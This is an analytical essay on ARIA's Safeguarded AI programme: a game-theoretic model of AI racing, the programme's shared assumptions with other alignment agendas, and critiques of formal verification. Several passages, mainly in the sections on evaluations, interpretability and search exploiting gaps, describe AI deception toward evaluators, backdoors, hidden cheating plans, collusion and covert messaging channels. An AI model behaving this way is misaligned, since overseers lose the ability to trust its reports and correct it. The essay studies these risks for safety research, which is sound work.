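These levels show how the plan changed within its first year. The original thesis asked for proven upper bounds on risk, which is level 9 for the verifier. In the August revision, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), Dalrymple said it was uncertain whether relying on such proofs was feasible, and also accepted levels 7 and 8. At level 7, the verifier searches for the worst cases and produces an estimate that approaches the true risk as computing time grows, but nobody can tell how far off the estimate still is when the computation stops. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier also limits the remaining error. By August, then, the programme was prepared to fund some methods that fell short of its director's own standard for a strong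 guarantee.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple expected people to dismiss the plan for several reasons, and he gave each technical area the job of proving one of them wrong. (The numbering here is that of 2024.)

TA1 Scaffolding was meant to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Its researchers would build a tool that let experts who are not mathematicians write and refine world-models and specifications. Models from different fields would have to fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change power demand in a grid model. This is difficult because the fields use different mathematics, from differential equations to networks of cause and effect. TA1 therefore began with theorists, many of them in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures combine. Software teams would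 then turn the theory into a database and proof checker with a usable interface.

TA2 Machine Learning was meant to convince sceptics that a provably safe AI system could compete economically. It would develop a controller for some complex system, at first only in simulation. The controller would have proven limits on its risk, yet perform better than uncertified controllers and cope better when things went wrong. Dalrymple wanted a single institution with strict security to do this work, and he expected it to keep most of its inventions secret, whereas TA1 would publish its code. He was worried about misuse, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would work equally well for a harmful one.

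The last claim was that even if such systems existed, nobody would use them, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. TA3 Applications was to refute this by getting an organisation to run such a system in its everyday operations. Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was already holding back automation and where mastering the problem would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He also required that scientists already understood the subject well and that small differences in starting conditions did not make prediction hopeless.

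He believed that success in any one area would be valuable, and that success in all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The second claim is too strong, because his criteria, though sensible for a first demonstration, exclude the cases in which a world-model is hardest to write. A certified grid controller would show that the method can work on a narrow task where the science is settled, but not that anyone can do the same for a general assistant that advises millions of people.

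### Why rivals might choose to wait

Even a perfect gatekeeper is useless if developers refuse to use it, and a developer that uses one may lose to a rival that doesn't. In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple models this as a game between two players, who could be rival states. Each chooses either a safe design, using the most powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, or mainstream AI without them. He assigns a value of 0 to an accident and 1 to winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well.

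He assumes that mainstream AI ends in an accident 50% of the time and a safe design 0.6% of the time. A player who chooses safety beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time, while two players who make the same choice each win half the time. If there is no accident, a player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the value. He expects safe designs to be shared projects, so he assumes that a player who loses to one gets 99% of what the winner gets.

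The safe design is also temporary. In his main example, ending the period of acute danger takes ten years, during which the safe design earns 16.9% of what unrestricted AI would have earned. After that, the players can use AI without restriction. He discounts future earnings at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time, so the years after the first ten account for 59% of all value. The safe path is therefore worth about 66% of the total (0.59 + 0.169 × 0.41).

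| Payoff to a player who chooses | If the rival chooses a safe design | If the rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| a safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players race, each has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.55 before accidents, and the accident risk halves this to 0.28. A player who races against a safe rival nearly always wins, but half of those wins end in an accident, so the expected payoff is only 0.51. A player who chooses safety while the other races nearly always loses and can expect 0.08.

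Each player therefore does best to copy the other. Choosing safety has a higher payoff than racing if the rival also chooses safety (0.66 against 0.51), but a lower one if the rival races (0.08 against 0.28). The game has two equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching alone. In one, both choose safety, and in the other, both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare. With Dalrymple's payoffs, a player should choose safety only if the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. That is more promising than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so neither player can rely on a promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

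Dalrymple thought that most people did not see the situation as a stag hunt. In his diagram of the game, the common view is that the safe path would take 30 years of research and earn 3% of what unrestricted AI would. On those figures, the players would rather race than have an agreement, even one that both kept. He hoped that a successful programme would persuade people that the safe path would take 13 years and earn 6%, which is just enough to make the game a stag hunt.

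The argument depends heavily on the 50% accident risk for mainstream AI. Dalrymple defends this figure as "minimally confident" because, with only two possible outcomes, an even split minimizes the largest possible error. But the same reasoning gives 50% for any technology that might cause a disaster, so it isn't evidence about AI in particular. If his other assumptions stay the same, the game is a stag hunt only when the accident risk of mainstream AI is between about 34% and 93%. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it each player does better by choosing safety, whatever the rival does. Dalrymple charts the effect of changing the risk, but he uses a discount rate of 1%, which makes the players more patient and lowers the bottom of the range to about 9%.

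The accident risk of the safe design matters much less. The game would still be a stag hunt if that risk were 20% instead of 0.6%. The players don't need a nearly perfect gatekeeper, but both must be very afraid of mainstream AI. If one player puts the risk of mainstream AI at 20%, racing is that player's best choice whatever the other does, and a rival who knows this should race as well.

Safeguarded AI could have shortened the safe path or raised its earnings, but Dalrymple did not design it to find out how dangerous mainstream AI is. The lower the players think that danger is, the more the programme would have had to cut the time or raise the earnings. If they put the danger at 20%, the safe path would have to take about five years instead of ten, or earn 53% instead of 17% of what unrestricted AI would earn in those ten years. At 10%, they would wait only about two years.

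## Which of its assumptions do other alignment approaches share?

Dalrymple's plan depends on several assumptions about AI, mathematics and the companies that build AI. Other alignment researchers rely on some of the same assumptions, so if a shared assumption is wrong, their work and his could both fail. The comparison is fairly easy to make because Dalrymple named his main assumptions before he joined ARIA.

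### Three hypotheses from 2022

Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he called them scientific sufficiency, deontic sufficiency and model-checking feasibility. (He added a fourth claim, that developers can confine an agent's plans to a fixed period, but was already "pretty confident" of it.)

Scientific sufficiency is the assumption that AI can help people build a world-model broad and accurate enough to get humanity safely through the years when a badly designed AI could destroy it. People must also understand this model as well as they understand existing science. Most other agendas in the guaranteed safe AI family, including Russell's, need something similar. Dalrymple once agreed with Russell's critics that a proof about a model proves nothing about the real world, but he came to think that good enough models were plausible. Bengio needs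 an accurate world-model for Scientist AI, though people need not understand all of it. Researchers in post-training, evaluations and interpretability don't need one, because they train, test or inspect the AI system itself. Their assumptions about the world are far more modest, for instance that next year's users will resemble this year's.

Deontic sufficiency is the assumption that people can write a specification as a list of warning measures they all understand, that an AI can keep every measure near zero, and that human survival is very likely if it does. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, gives his comparison with loud music. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hoped to define harm as the violation of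 boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. An AI that met such a specification would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

Nearly everyone in alignment has to tell an AI what to avoid. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values. The reviewers took their list of problems from Dalrymple's 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, so he and much of the field at least recognise the same problems. But few of the other approaches require people to write down what the AI must avoid in mathematics. A company can ask people which of two replies they prefer without ever defining harm. Dalrymple's task is easier in another respect, because he wanted to specify only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps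 a few limited jobs, such as supplying clean water. Deontic sufficiency could therefore be false even if post-training works, or true even if post-training fails.

Model-checking feasibility is the assumption that a formally verified algorithm can prove useful limits on how a trained neural network will behave in the world-model. AI would speed the algorithm up without affecting whether its results are correct. In branch and bound, for example, the algorithm divides the possible situations into groups, sets aside each group for which it can prove a safe limit, and divides the rest again. An AI can suggest where to divide. A bad or even malicious suggestion wastes computing time, but it can't get a false proof accepted.

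Hardly any approach outside formal verification depends on this third hypothesis, so it is the plan's most distinctive technical assumption. But Dalrymple also requires proofs to become feasible soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. The hypothesis is therefore partly about timing and adoption, where the plan has much more in common with its rivals.

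Dalrymple thought that if any hypothesis proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, since an algorithm that finds no proofs produces no certificate, but much less convincing for scientific sufficiency. The imaginary engineers who left the car chargers out of their credal set had a valid certificate, and they could have followed the whole procedure without learning that their model was incomplete.

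### Post-training and evaluations

Developers who rely on post-training assume that graders can recognise good behaviour, and that a model which behaves well on graded examples will also behave well elsewhere. The second assumption looked doubtful by 2025. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which language models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in a wide range of other areas. In another, standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor that researchers had planted to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Dung and Mai also quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

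The gatekeeper could still check a finished controller if post-training failed in these ways. Researchers have many theories about why a network might turn out badly, and Dalrymple argued that with a proof, they don't need to know which is right. A controller with a dangerous backdoor would violate the specification on some input, so it could not have a valid certificate unless the world-model left that input out.

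The helper models are more of a worry because companies use post-training to make them cooperative. A helper with hidden bad tendencies could leave a critical fault out of the world-model, and the proof checker would not detect the omission. The plan therefore needs post-training to work reasonably well on the helpers, though not on the controller. ARIA acknowledged this kind of dependence in 2026.

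Evaluators assume that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a deceptive system could look for features that occur only in tests and behave well when it finds them. This trick wouldn't work against a proof, which covers both tests and real use. But a change in the world could make both methods unreliable. If households start to use electricity in new ways, old test results become unreliable, and so does a world-model fitted to old data. Unlike a test score, wide credal sets and the run-time monitor would give some protection against such changes.

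### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers assume that they can find the parts of a network that matter, and that those parts keep their meaning once developers start to rely on them. In representation engineering, one method that Dung and Mai review, researchers give a model many examples of a concept such as honesty and record the network's internal activity. They look for a pattern that accompanies the concept, then strengthen or weaken it. Dung and Mai consider this method potentially effective even on very capable models, and think it needs few resources. But a model that learned to deceive early in training might give misleading readings, and training a model against the method's readings might teach it to deceive more skilfully.

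An easier way to look for problems is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. But Anthropic found in 2025 that its reasoning models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing about them.

None of this would stop Safeguarded AI from working, because Dalrymple didn't need anyone to understand the controller. When a critic objected that a useful network will always be bigger than people's understanding of it, he replied that a model checker works with the whole network, including the parts that nobody can interpret. People would have to understand the world-model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues defend this choice with the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than any strategy that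 plays it well. They accept that whether the same is true elsewhere is an empirical question. The rules of a hospital would have to include the habits of its staff and the biology of its patients, so the advantage may be much smaller there.

Interpretability research and Dalrymple's plan both assume that machines and people can describe the world in the same concepts. Some theorists expect this because they think there are "natural abstractions", concepts so useful for prediction that any capable mind would arrive at them. Dalrymple cited the idea as a reason to expect compact specifications, and he noted that some of the same research would benefit both his plan and attempts to extract a network's knowledge. If the best descriptions of the world use concepts that people can't grasp, interpretability researchers will not find familiar ideas inside the network, and nobody will be able to write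 a world-model that is both accurate and readable.

### Scalable oversight and automated alignment research

Scalable oversight works only if people, with help, can judge work that they couldn't have done themselves. In debate, the best-known version, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Dung and Mai warn that the debaters could collude, and that at some level of ability they would make arguments no human could evaluate. Dalrymple shared the concern about collusion, which he thought probably approaches certainty in a two-player debate as AIs become superintelligent. But Eric Drexler, the engineer whose "open agency" model gave the plan its original name, persuaded him that collusion is avoidable among large numbers of AIs with carefully separated tasks.

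Safeguarded AI needs people to supervise AI in this sense too, though only for the world-model and the specification, not for the proof. Dalrymple planned to have AIs help these reviewers. Some would search for events that the world-model allows but experts find very surprising, and others for outcomes that meet the specification but that people would hate. The second search is a good way to find gaps in a specification, but the first is less good at finding gaps in the world-model, because it can't find events that the model leaves out.

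Many developers hope to go further and have AI do alignment research itself. In an interview with Bengio, the podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the leading companies as trying to get current models to design their successors as soon as possible. Bengio thinks this is absurd while nobody can trust the models. The strategy assumes that AI will become useful for research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and that people will be able to tell sound research from research that only looks sound.

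Kolly and Segerie compared the plan with OpenAI's 2023 plan to automate alignment research. OpenAI meant to leave the search for a solution to future AI, while Dalrymple had already proposed one, but both plans needed help from AI close to human level. Kolly and Segerie expected AI to be able to assist with alignment research well before it could write the world-model, so they thought OpenAI's plan might be more realistic. Both plans fail if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. If AI is useful and safe for only a short period, automated alignment research may have time to succeed where Dalrymple's plan does not.

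However, Dalrymple can restrict some of his AI helpers much more tightly than an AI that does research. He and his colleagues suggest training the proof-finding AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. Such an AI would know little about people or how to influence them. The AIs that describe electricity grids and the people who use them can't be restricted in this way, so their operators would have to rely on the monitoring and restrictions that AI control specialists develop for models that may be untrustworthy.

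### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, who study what it means for a system to have goals, need their theory to mature before advanced AI arrives and to describe the systems companies actually build. Dalrymple borrowed a lot from them, including infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, and work on boundaries by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant.

Dalrymple left Kosoy and Appel's most ambitious ideas out of his plan. These include a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, in which everything of value is a kind of computation. Dalrymple thought this line of work was probably necessary for a permanent solution to alignment, but he expected AI systems built on the theory to be unsafe if used as a stopgap. His plan is to draw a fixed boundary between the AI and its surroundings and prove properties of what crosses it, so it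 could succeed even if nobody finds a satisfactory theory of agency.

The plan could also survive if infra-Bayesianism failed, because mathematicians have invented credal sets many times under different names. But it does need some version of that mathematics to become practical for large models. Agent-foundations researchers and Dalrymple could both fail because the theory isn't ready in time, though Dalrymple needs much less of it.

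### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals that has two parts. One generates theories about the world and weights them by the evidence, and the other uses the weighted theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the system estimated a 2% chance that another AI's next action would cause harm, and that chance exceeded the operators' limit, they could block the action.

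Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), it started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero argues that when companies train models to please users, the models learn to produce answers for their effects, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero's central component, the Predictor, is trained only to describe the world accurately, not to act or hold a conversation.

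Accuracy alone doesn't prove that the Predictor has no goals, so its designers need a further argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case. To pursue a goal of its own, the Predictor would have to slant its answers in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero's researchers argue that such patterns are rare in a network before training and that nothing in training directly rewards them. Bengio similarly claimed in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. He expects the system to be trustworthy when it is confident, though it may fail to report things it knows.

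Scientist AI would provide a different kind of safety from a gatekeeper. Bengio wants to train an AI whose answers people can believe, whereas Dalrymple wanted to use AIs without having to believe them. If predictors develop goals after all, Scientist AI could mislead the people who rely on it for protection.

Dalrymple's and Bengio's proposals both need an accurate world-model. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an "Engineer AI", which would produce designs with safety proofs for conventional software to check, much as Dalrymple proposed. The paper argues that Engineer AI shares the difficulties of Scientist AI, since proofs about safety in the world also depend on a world-model. This is right about accuracy, but Dalrymple's plan also needs a model that people can understand. Scientist AI could succeed even if an accurate model is too complicated for people to follow, because Bengio's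 near-term plans use neural networks for the world-model. Each proposal might therefore work if the other fails, but both would fail if neither could model the world accurately.

The table sums up which failures would carry over to the original plan.

| Approach | What would sink it | Would this sink the original plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Not on the controller; possibly through the helpers |
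| Evaluations | Systems behave differently in use than in tests | No if they recognise tests; possibly if the world changes |
| Interpretability | People can't read what happens inside a network | No, unless they can't understand an accurate world-model either |
| Scalable oversight | People can't judge work that is beyond their own ability | Yes for the world-model and specification; no for the proof |
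| Automated alignment research | AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful | Yes |
| Agent foundations | The theory comes too late or doesn't fit real systems | Only if credal sets and similar tools also remain impractical |
| Scientist AI | The predictor develops goals, or its world-model is wrong | No for hidden goals; yes for an inaccurate world-model |

Dung and Mai didn't assess Safeguarded AI, but their seven conditions give a rough check on these answers. Two would threaten the plan even if its technical parts worked: developers who won't make sacrifices for safety, and AI capabilities that grow too fast. The other five are early deception, collusion, bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow training task, dangerous generalisation, and tasks that are as hard to check as to do. A certified controller should be safe from all five if the world-model and specification are sound. But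 the AI helpers that draft the world-model and specification are exposed to all five, which makes human review of their drafts the weakest barrier in the plan.

### Helpers, reviewers, time and consent

The plan overlaps most with rival approaches in its non-mathematical requirements, including access to frontier models. Interpretability researchers and evaluators outside the AI companies also depend on that access, and a company could withdraw it from all of them at once. LawZero would be less vulnerable to this in the long run because Bengio eventually wants to train Scientist AI from scratch, though that would take a lot of computing power.

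It also needs AI that is very capable but still safe to use. Kolly and Segerie thought that an AI able to write the world-model would be more advanced than one able to publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They thought AI could start to improve itself at roughly the latter level. On their view, AI would become good enough to help only after the most dangerous period had begun, so the plan would require very strong international coordination to prevent a race.

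Reviewers could also be in short supply. Dalrymple's precedent was Google's codebase, which has several billion lines and, he wrote, at least three human reviewers for every line. But Google's reviewers work in languages many programmers know. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy said only three people in the world fully understood her main series of posts on infra-Bayesianism. The experts on power grids and epidemics would not need to master the theory, but they would need software that lets them spot mistakes without understanding it. Scalable oversight has a similar shortage of qualified people, and better tools for reviewers would help both approaches.

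Time is a more serious problem. In the original thesis, Dalrymple said ARIA was looking for research that could open up new options in 3 to 10 years. The earlier roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's explanation was more urgent, requiring AI companies to commit to the plan by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium to be credible by 2029. One of the two later wrote that the plan would probably not happen in time. Dalrymple had chosen it partly for speed. He would have preferred AIs that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but he feared nobody would know how to build them before human-level AI arrived. Wiblin reports that critics of Scientist AI also say it may come too late to matter.

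The plan also requires developers to accept restrictions. Kolly and Segerie expected that the leading companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while others trained and verified a system. A later reviewer of the plan found international coordination an even bigger obstacle than he had thought, and added that every other plan faces it too. Post-training is an exception, since it makes companies' products better and they already use it without any agreement. By contrast, Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to perform considerably worse, though Bengio disputes that it has to be more expensive.

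Dalrymple and colleagues fairly reply that evaluators must test each new model again, while people who have good specifications and verification tools can reuse them to certify new systems more cheaply in the long term. The savings come only after somebody has paid for the first system, and a company in a race may not be able to wait for them.

### Failures of technique and failures of time

If capable models learn to fake good behaviour, and post-training, evaluations and perhaps interpretability all fail, a gatekeeper could still reject a dangerous controller, provided that reviewers had caught any sabotage by the helpers. The original plan's risk of technical failures like this one is fairly weakly correlated with that of mainstream alignment work. The correlation is higher with Scientist AI, because it also needs an accurate world-model, and higher still among the various agendas for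 guaranteed safe AI.

The pattern is different when approaches fail for lack of time or adoption. There are hardly any cases in which other approaches lack time or developers' support and Dalrymple's plan has enough of both. If AI becomes uncontrollable within three years, almost every unfinished approach fails, and Dalrymple's plan is among the least likely to be ready because it first needs new mathematics, new software and a readable model of the world. If developers refuse any safeguard that slows them down, they will still use post-training but not the gatekeeper.

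This also affects how much the plan adds when it succeeds, which depends, as in the earlier arithmetic, on how often the other approaches fail in those cases. If the plan succeeds, researchers have probably had many years to work and developers have been willing to wait, which gives the other approaches a better chance too. Comparing only the techniques therefore makes the plan look more independent than it is.

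More time would not fix every other approach, though. Someone who thinks no finite set of tests can expose a sufficiently capable deceptive AI should expect the faults of post-training and testing to remain after ten more years of work. That person has a much stronger reason to want a proof than someone who sees those faults as ordinary engineering problems.

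## How likely is the approach to work, and what have its projects shown?

A distinct research agenda adds nothing if it cannot work. Two critics who like formal verification have argued at length that guaranteed safe AI promises too much. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, drawing on experience maintaining a software-testing library that about a million developers use.

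Ammann answered them both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, before she took over the programme. She argued only that the approach deserves serious investment, even though it may fail and wouldn't deal with every risk from AI. Some of the objections are fatal only to the hope of guarding any advanced AI system, whatever it does, but others are also problems for narrower goals, such as certifying a controller for an electricity grid.

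### What the world-model leaves out

Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

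He expects AI threats to be much harder to model than a landing. He argues that to predict whether a new virus will harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Scientists would also need to know the body's exact starting state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

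Ammann replies that a world-model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a patient, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This test would err on the side of safety, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies.

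That answers the demand for a full simulation well, but it doesn't deal with omissions. Dickson notes that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Such a sequence needs no protein to get in, so it would pass Ammann's test. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the DNA proposal that both critics attack, said in a comment on Ammann's post that he had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers can design a machine with such a proof in mind, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

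Hatfield-Dodds would say this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the list, or the world-model, matches reality. He would rather people spent their time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Writing a world-model also requires asking what could go wrong, so the two activities overlap more than he suggests. But he is right that a proof adds little where the main danger is an incomplete list.

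An early critic of Dalrymple's 2022 plan thought much of the difficulty lay in finding a credal set wide enough to expose any trick an AI might try but narrow enough to let a useful policy pass. The critic argued that if this is possible for the whole world, it should be possible in a toy example first. By the critic's account, Dalrymple agreed and said such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate.

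Models of the grid can be wrong too, as the forgotten car chargers showed. But engineers know the equations for power flow and can check a model against years of records before they rely on it. A grid operator would still need to know how wrong the model could be before trusting a certificate. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the researchers used three imaginary springs instead. The robot went on to beat most human players, but nobody had proved how far the springs' behaviour could differ from the rubber's.

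Ammann would rely on the run-time monitor and the backup controller to catch such errors. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this is an excellent idea, but pointless if you believe you have a guarantee. That seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which the monitor tests. A better criticism is that some failures leave no time to switch to the backup. If a million chargers disconnect within a second, the monitor may detect it too late.

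### Harms that nobody can define

Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot will never misinform people. A user may post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't tell whose beliefs to model. Genuine photographs can mislead people who see them out of context, and it isn't clear whether a specification should count them as misinformation.

One reader of the 2022 plan worried more generally that people have no formal definition of what they want, so they would have to judge any proposed specification informally. The reader thought people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long, and asked why not rely on informal judgement from the start. Dalrymple answered that people's judgements are inconsistent, and that societies have reduced harm by making increasingly formal rules against the worst conduct.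 He wanted the specification to work like a law of this kind. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but laws work partly because a judge can interpret them when a case doesn't fit the wording, which a proof checker can't do.

Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. She also thinks the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The chatbot concession matters a great deal, because much of current AI use is conversation.

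It hardly affects the grid controller, whose specification can take the form of a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another. For example, the controller might have to meet demand while keeping the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and every power line below its rated load. Grid engineers already work to limits like these. They would still need someone to decide which districts lose power first in a shortage, but they could then write that decision down.

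A specification need not require perfection, because it can include a probability of harm. Martinez Suñe made this point in a comment correcting Dickson, who took the advocates to be promising a failure rate of 0%.

### Proofs about very large systems

Hatfield-Dodds's simpler objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round those parameters when they store them, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers may be irrelevant to the program that actually runs.

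Ammann largely agrees, and replies that guaranteed safe AI isn't meant to provide guarantees about large AI models. Omohundro also expects methods that work on small neural networks to be impractical for the networks behind current language models. He would not restrict what the large model computes, but would require it to supply a proof with each answer. The proof must show that a program it writes meets its specification, or that an action it proposes is safe.

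This is a sensible way round the problem, but it changes the plan. Dalrymple's third hypothesis in 2022 was that an algorithm could prove that a trained network's behaviour stays within useful limits. If operators instead check the network's outputs one at a time, they can't know in advance how often it will produce something they can use, and they need a safe fallback for when a proof fails or comes late. Checking each output would suit a controller that acts every few minutes better than one that must react in milliseconds. Alternatively, the large model could design a small controller, which engineers would verify once.

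Finding the proofs has become less of a problem. Even Dickson expected AI to help with this, and Ammann could point to a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then. But Dickson's doubts were about modelling and specification, and a mathematics benchmark score is little evidence of progress on those.

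Even if the controller is small, the grid it has to run is large. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it intractable to construct certificates for large interconnected systems as a whole. Chip designers have a similar difficulty, so they formally verify small parts of a design and rely on randomised simulation for the whole. In 2023, one team needed a 7.5-hour run to prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly, even after splitting the problem into easier cases.

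In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) still describe formal guarantees for neural controllers in large interconnected systems as "a fundamental challenge". They tested their method on groups of robots and lines of vehicles, and reduced the work by reusing certificates between systems with the same structure. So scale is a serious obstacle for narrow uses too, and probably the most serious one for a national grid.

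### A search that finds the gaps

An omission in the world-model becomes more dangerous when a powerful search is used to find the best certified controller. Suppose the model leaves out the wear that heat causes in underground cables. Running cables hot then has no downside in the model, so the search will tend to select controllers that do so, even if no AI intends any harm. The early critic made the same point about the whole plan, arguing that anything able to find a policy that satisfies the theorem will also tend to exploit the theorem's weak spots.

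A more capable AI might deliberately look for weak spots in the model. Dalrymple accepted that an AI could sometimes study the model and work out that the real world must behave differently. He thought that there were probably few such weak spots and that people could patch them, but he offered this as an intuition.

Ammann responds partly by limiting the approach to systems that could manipulate people or copy themselves out of a company's computers, but couldn't discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. She doesn't claim it would protect anyone from more capable systems.

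Ammann would also limit what an AI can communicate. Suppose a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys a single bit of information, so it can't hide a message in its choice of answer. Few practical tasks have only one correct answer. If an AI may choose among 1,024 acceptable schedules for a grid, each choice can carry ten bits, so a hundred choices can carry a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of text. Ammann would accept some freedom of this kind if it had an upper limit.

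Readers of her post pointed out that nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive from a manipulative AI, and that the AI could send more by varying how long it takes to reply. One reader asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work would fit such restrictions. Most of it probably would not, because there is no single correct legal brief or marketing plan.

Even when a proof is complete, the machine in use may differ from the one it describes. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine has no secret backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with hardware that people have good reason to trust. A grid operator can inspect its own equipment, but someone using a chatbot on a distant server would need the company's cooperation.

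Hatfield-Dodds adds that people can get round the restrictions themselves. They can turn a safe tool into an agent with a trivial loop, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Omohundro accepts that this matters. He thinks the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm.

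These objections are much weaker against a grid controller, which sends commands to switches instead of words to people and needs to know little about the world outside the grid. The hot cables remain a problem, but engineers can deal with it in the usual way, by regularly comparing the model with the equipment and recertifying the controller.

### Feasible uses and important ones

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language when they discuss feasibility, but talk about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and had been offered co-authorship, but he called the approach "vaporware". He said he would love to see a demonstration, and that no quantity of detailed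 papers would convince him without one.

The complaint is fair, and Ammann answers it only in part. She argues that many narrow systems could together cover a wide range of uses. Verified software, hardware and infrastructure would also leave criminals and rogue AI systems with less to attack. This could be a large benefit, but it wouldn't stop an AI from manipulating people, or a company from deploying a dangerous system without a gatekeeper. Other agendas would still have to make general-purpose AI safe.

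The approach looks unlikely to work by the strict standard used earlier, that an agenda must be enough by itself. If Dalrymple's three hypotheses are independent and each has even odds of being true, the chance that all are true is 12.5%. Adding even odds that the approach is ready in time and that developers consent to it reduces this to about 3%. Raising all five odds to 80% gives 33%. These inputs are guesses, but the critics' arguments and Ammann's own concessions make 80% hard to defend for the first two hypotheses, at least for AI that deals with people in open-ended ways.

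It is much more likely that somebody can build a certified controller for one well-understood domain. Neither critique rules this out, and Dickson himself expects verification to make self-driving cars and drones safer. It is still unclear how much this would cost and how large a system it could cover. A commenter who thought "vaporware" was unfair pointed out that ARIA and others were already funding projects that should serve as tests.

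### Neural networks as proofs

One of the programme's theory teams had results by October 2024. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) used neural networks as proof certificates for computer hardware designs. A model checker tries to show that every possible run of a system has a stated property. Existing tools do this by exploring the system's states symbolically, which can take days even for a small circuit.

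The certificate is a function of the system's state, like the danger score for a grid. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that engineers have usually designed such functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. A neural network can instead learn them from examples.

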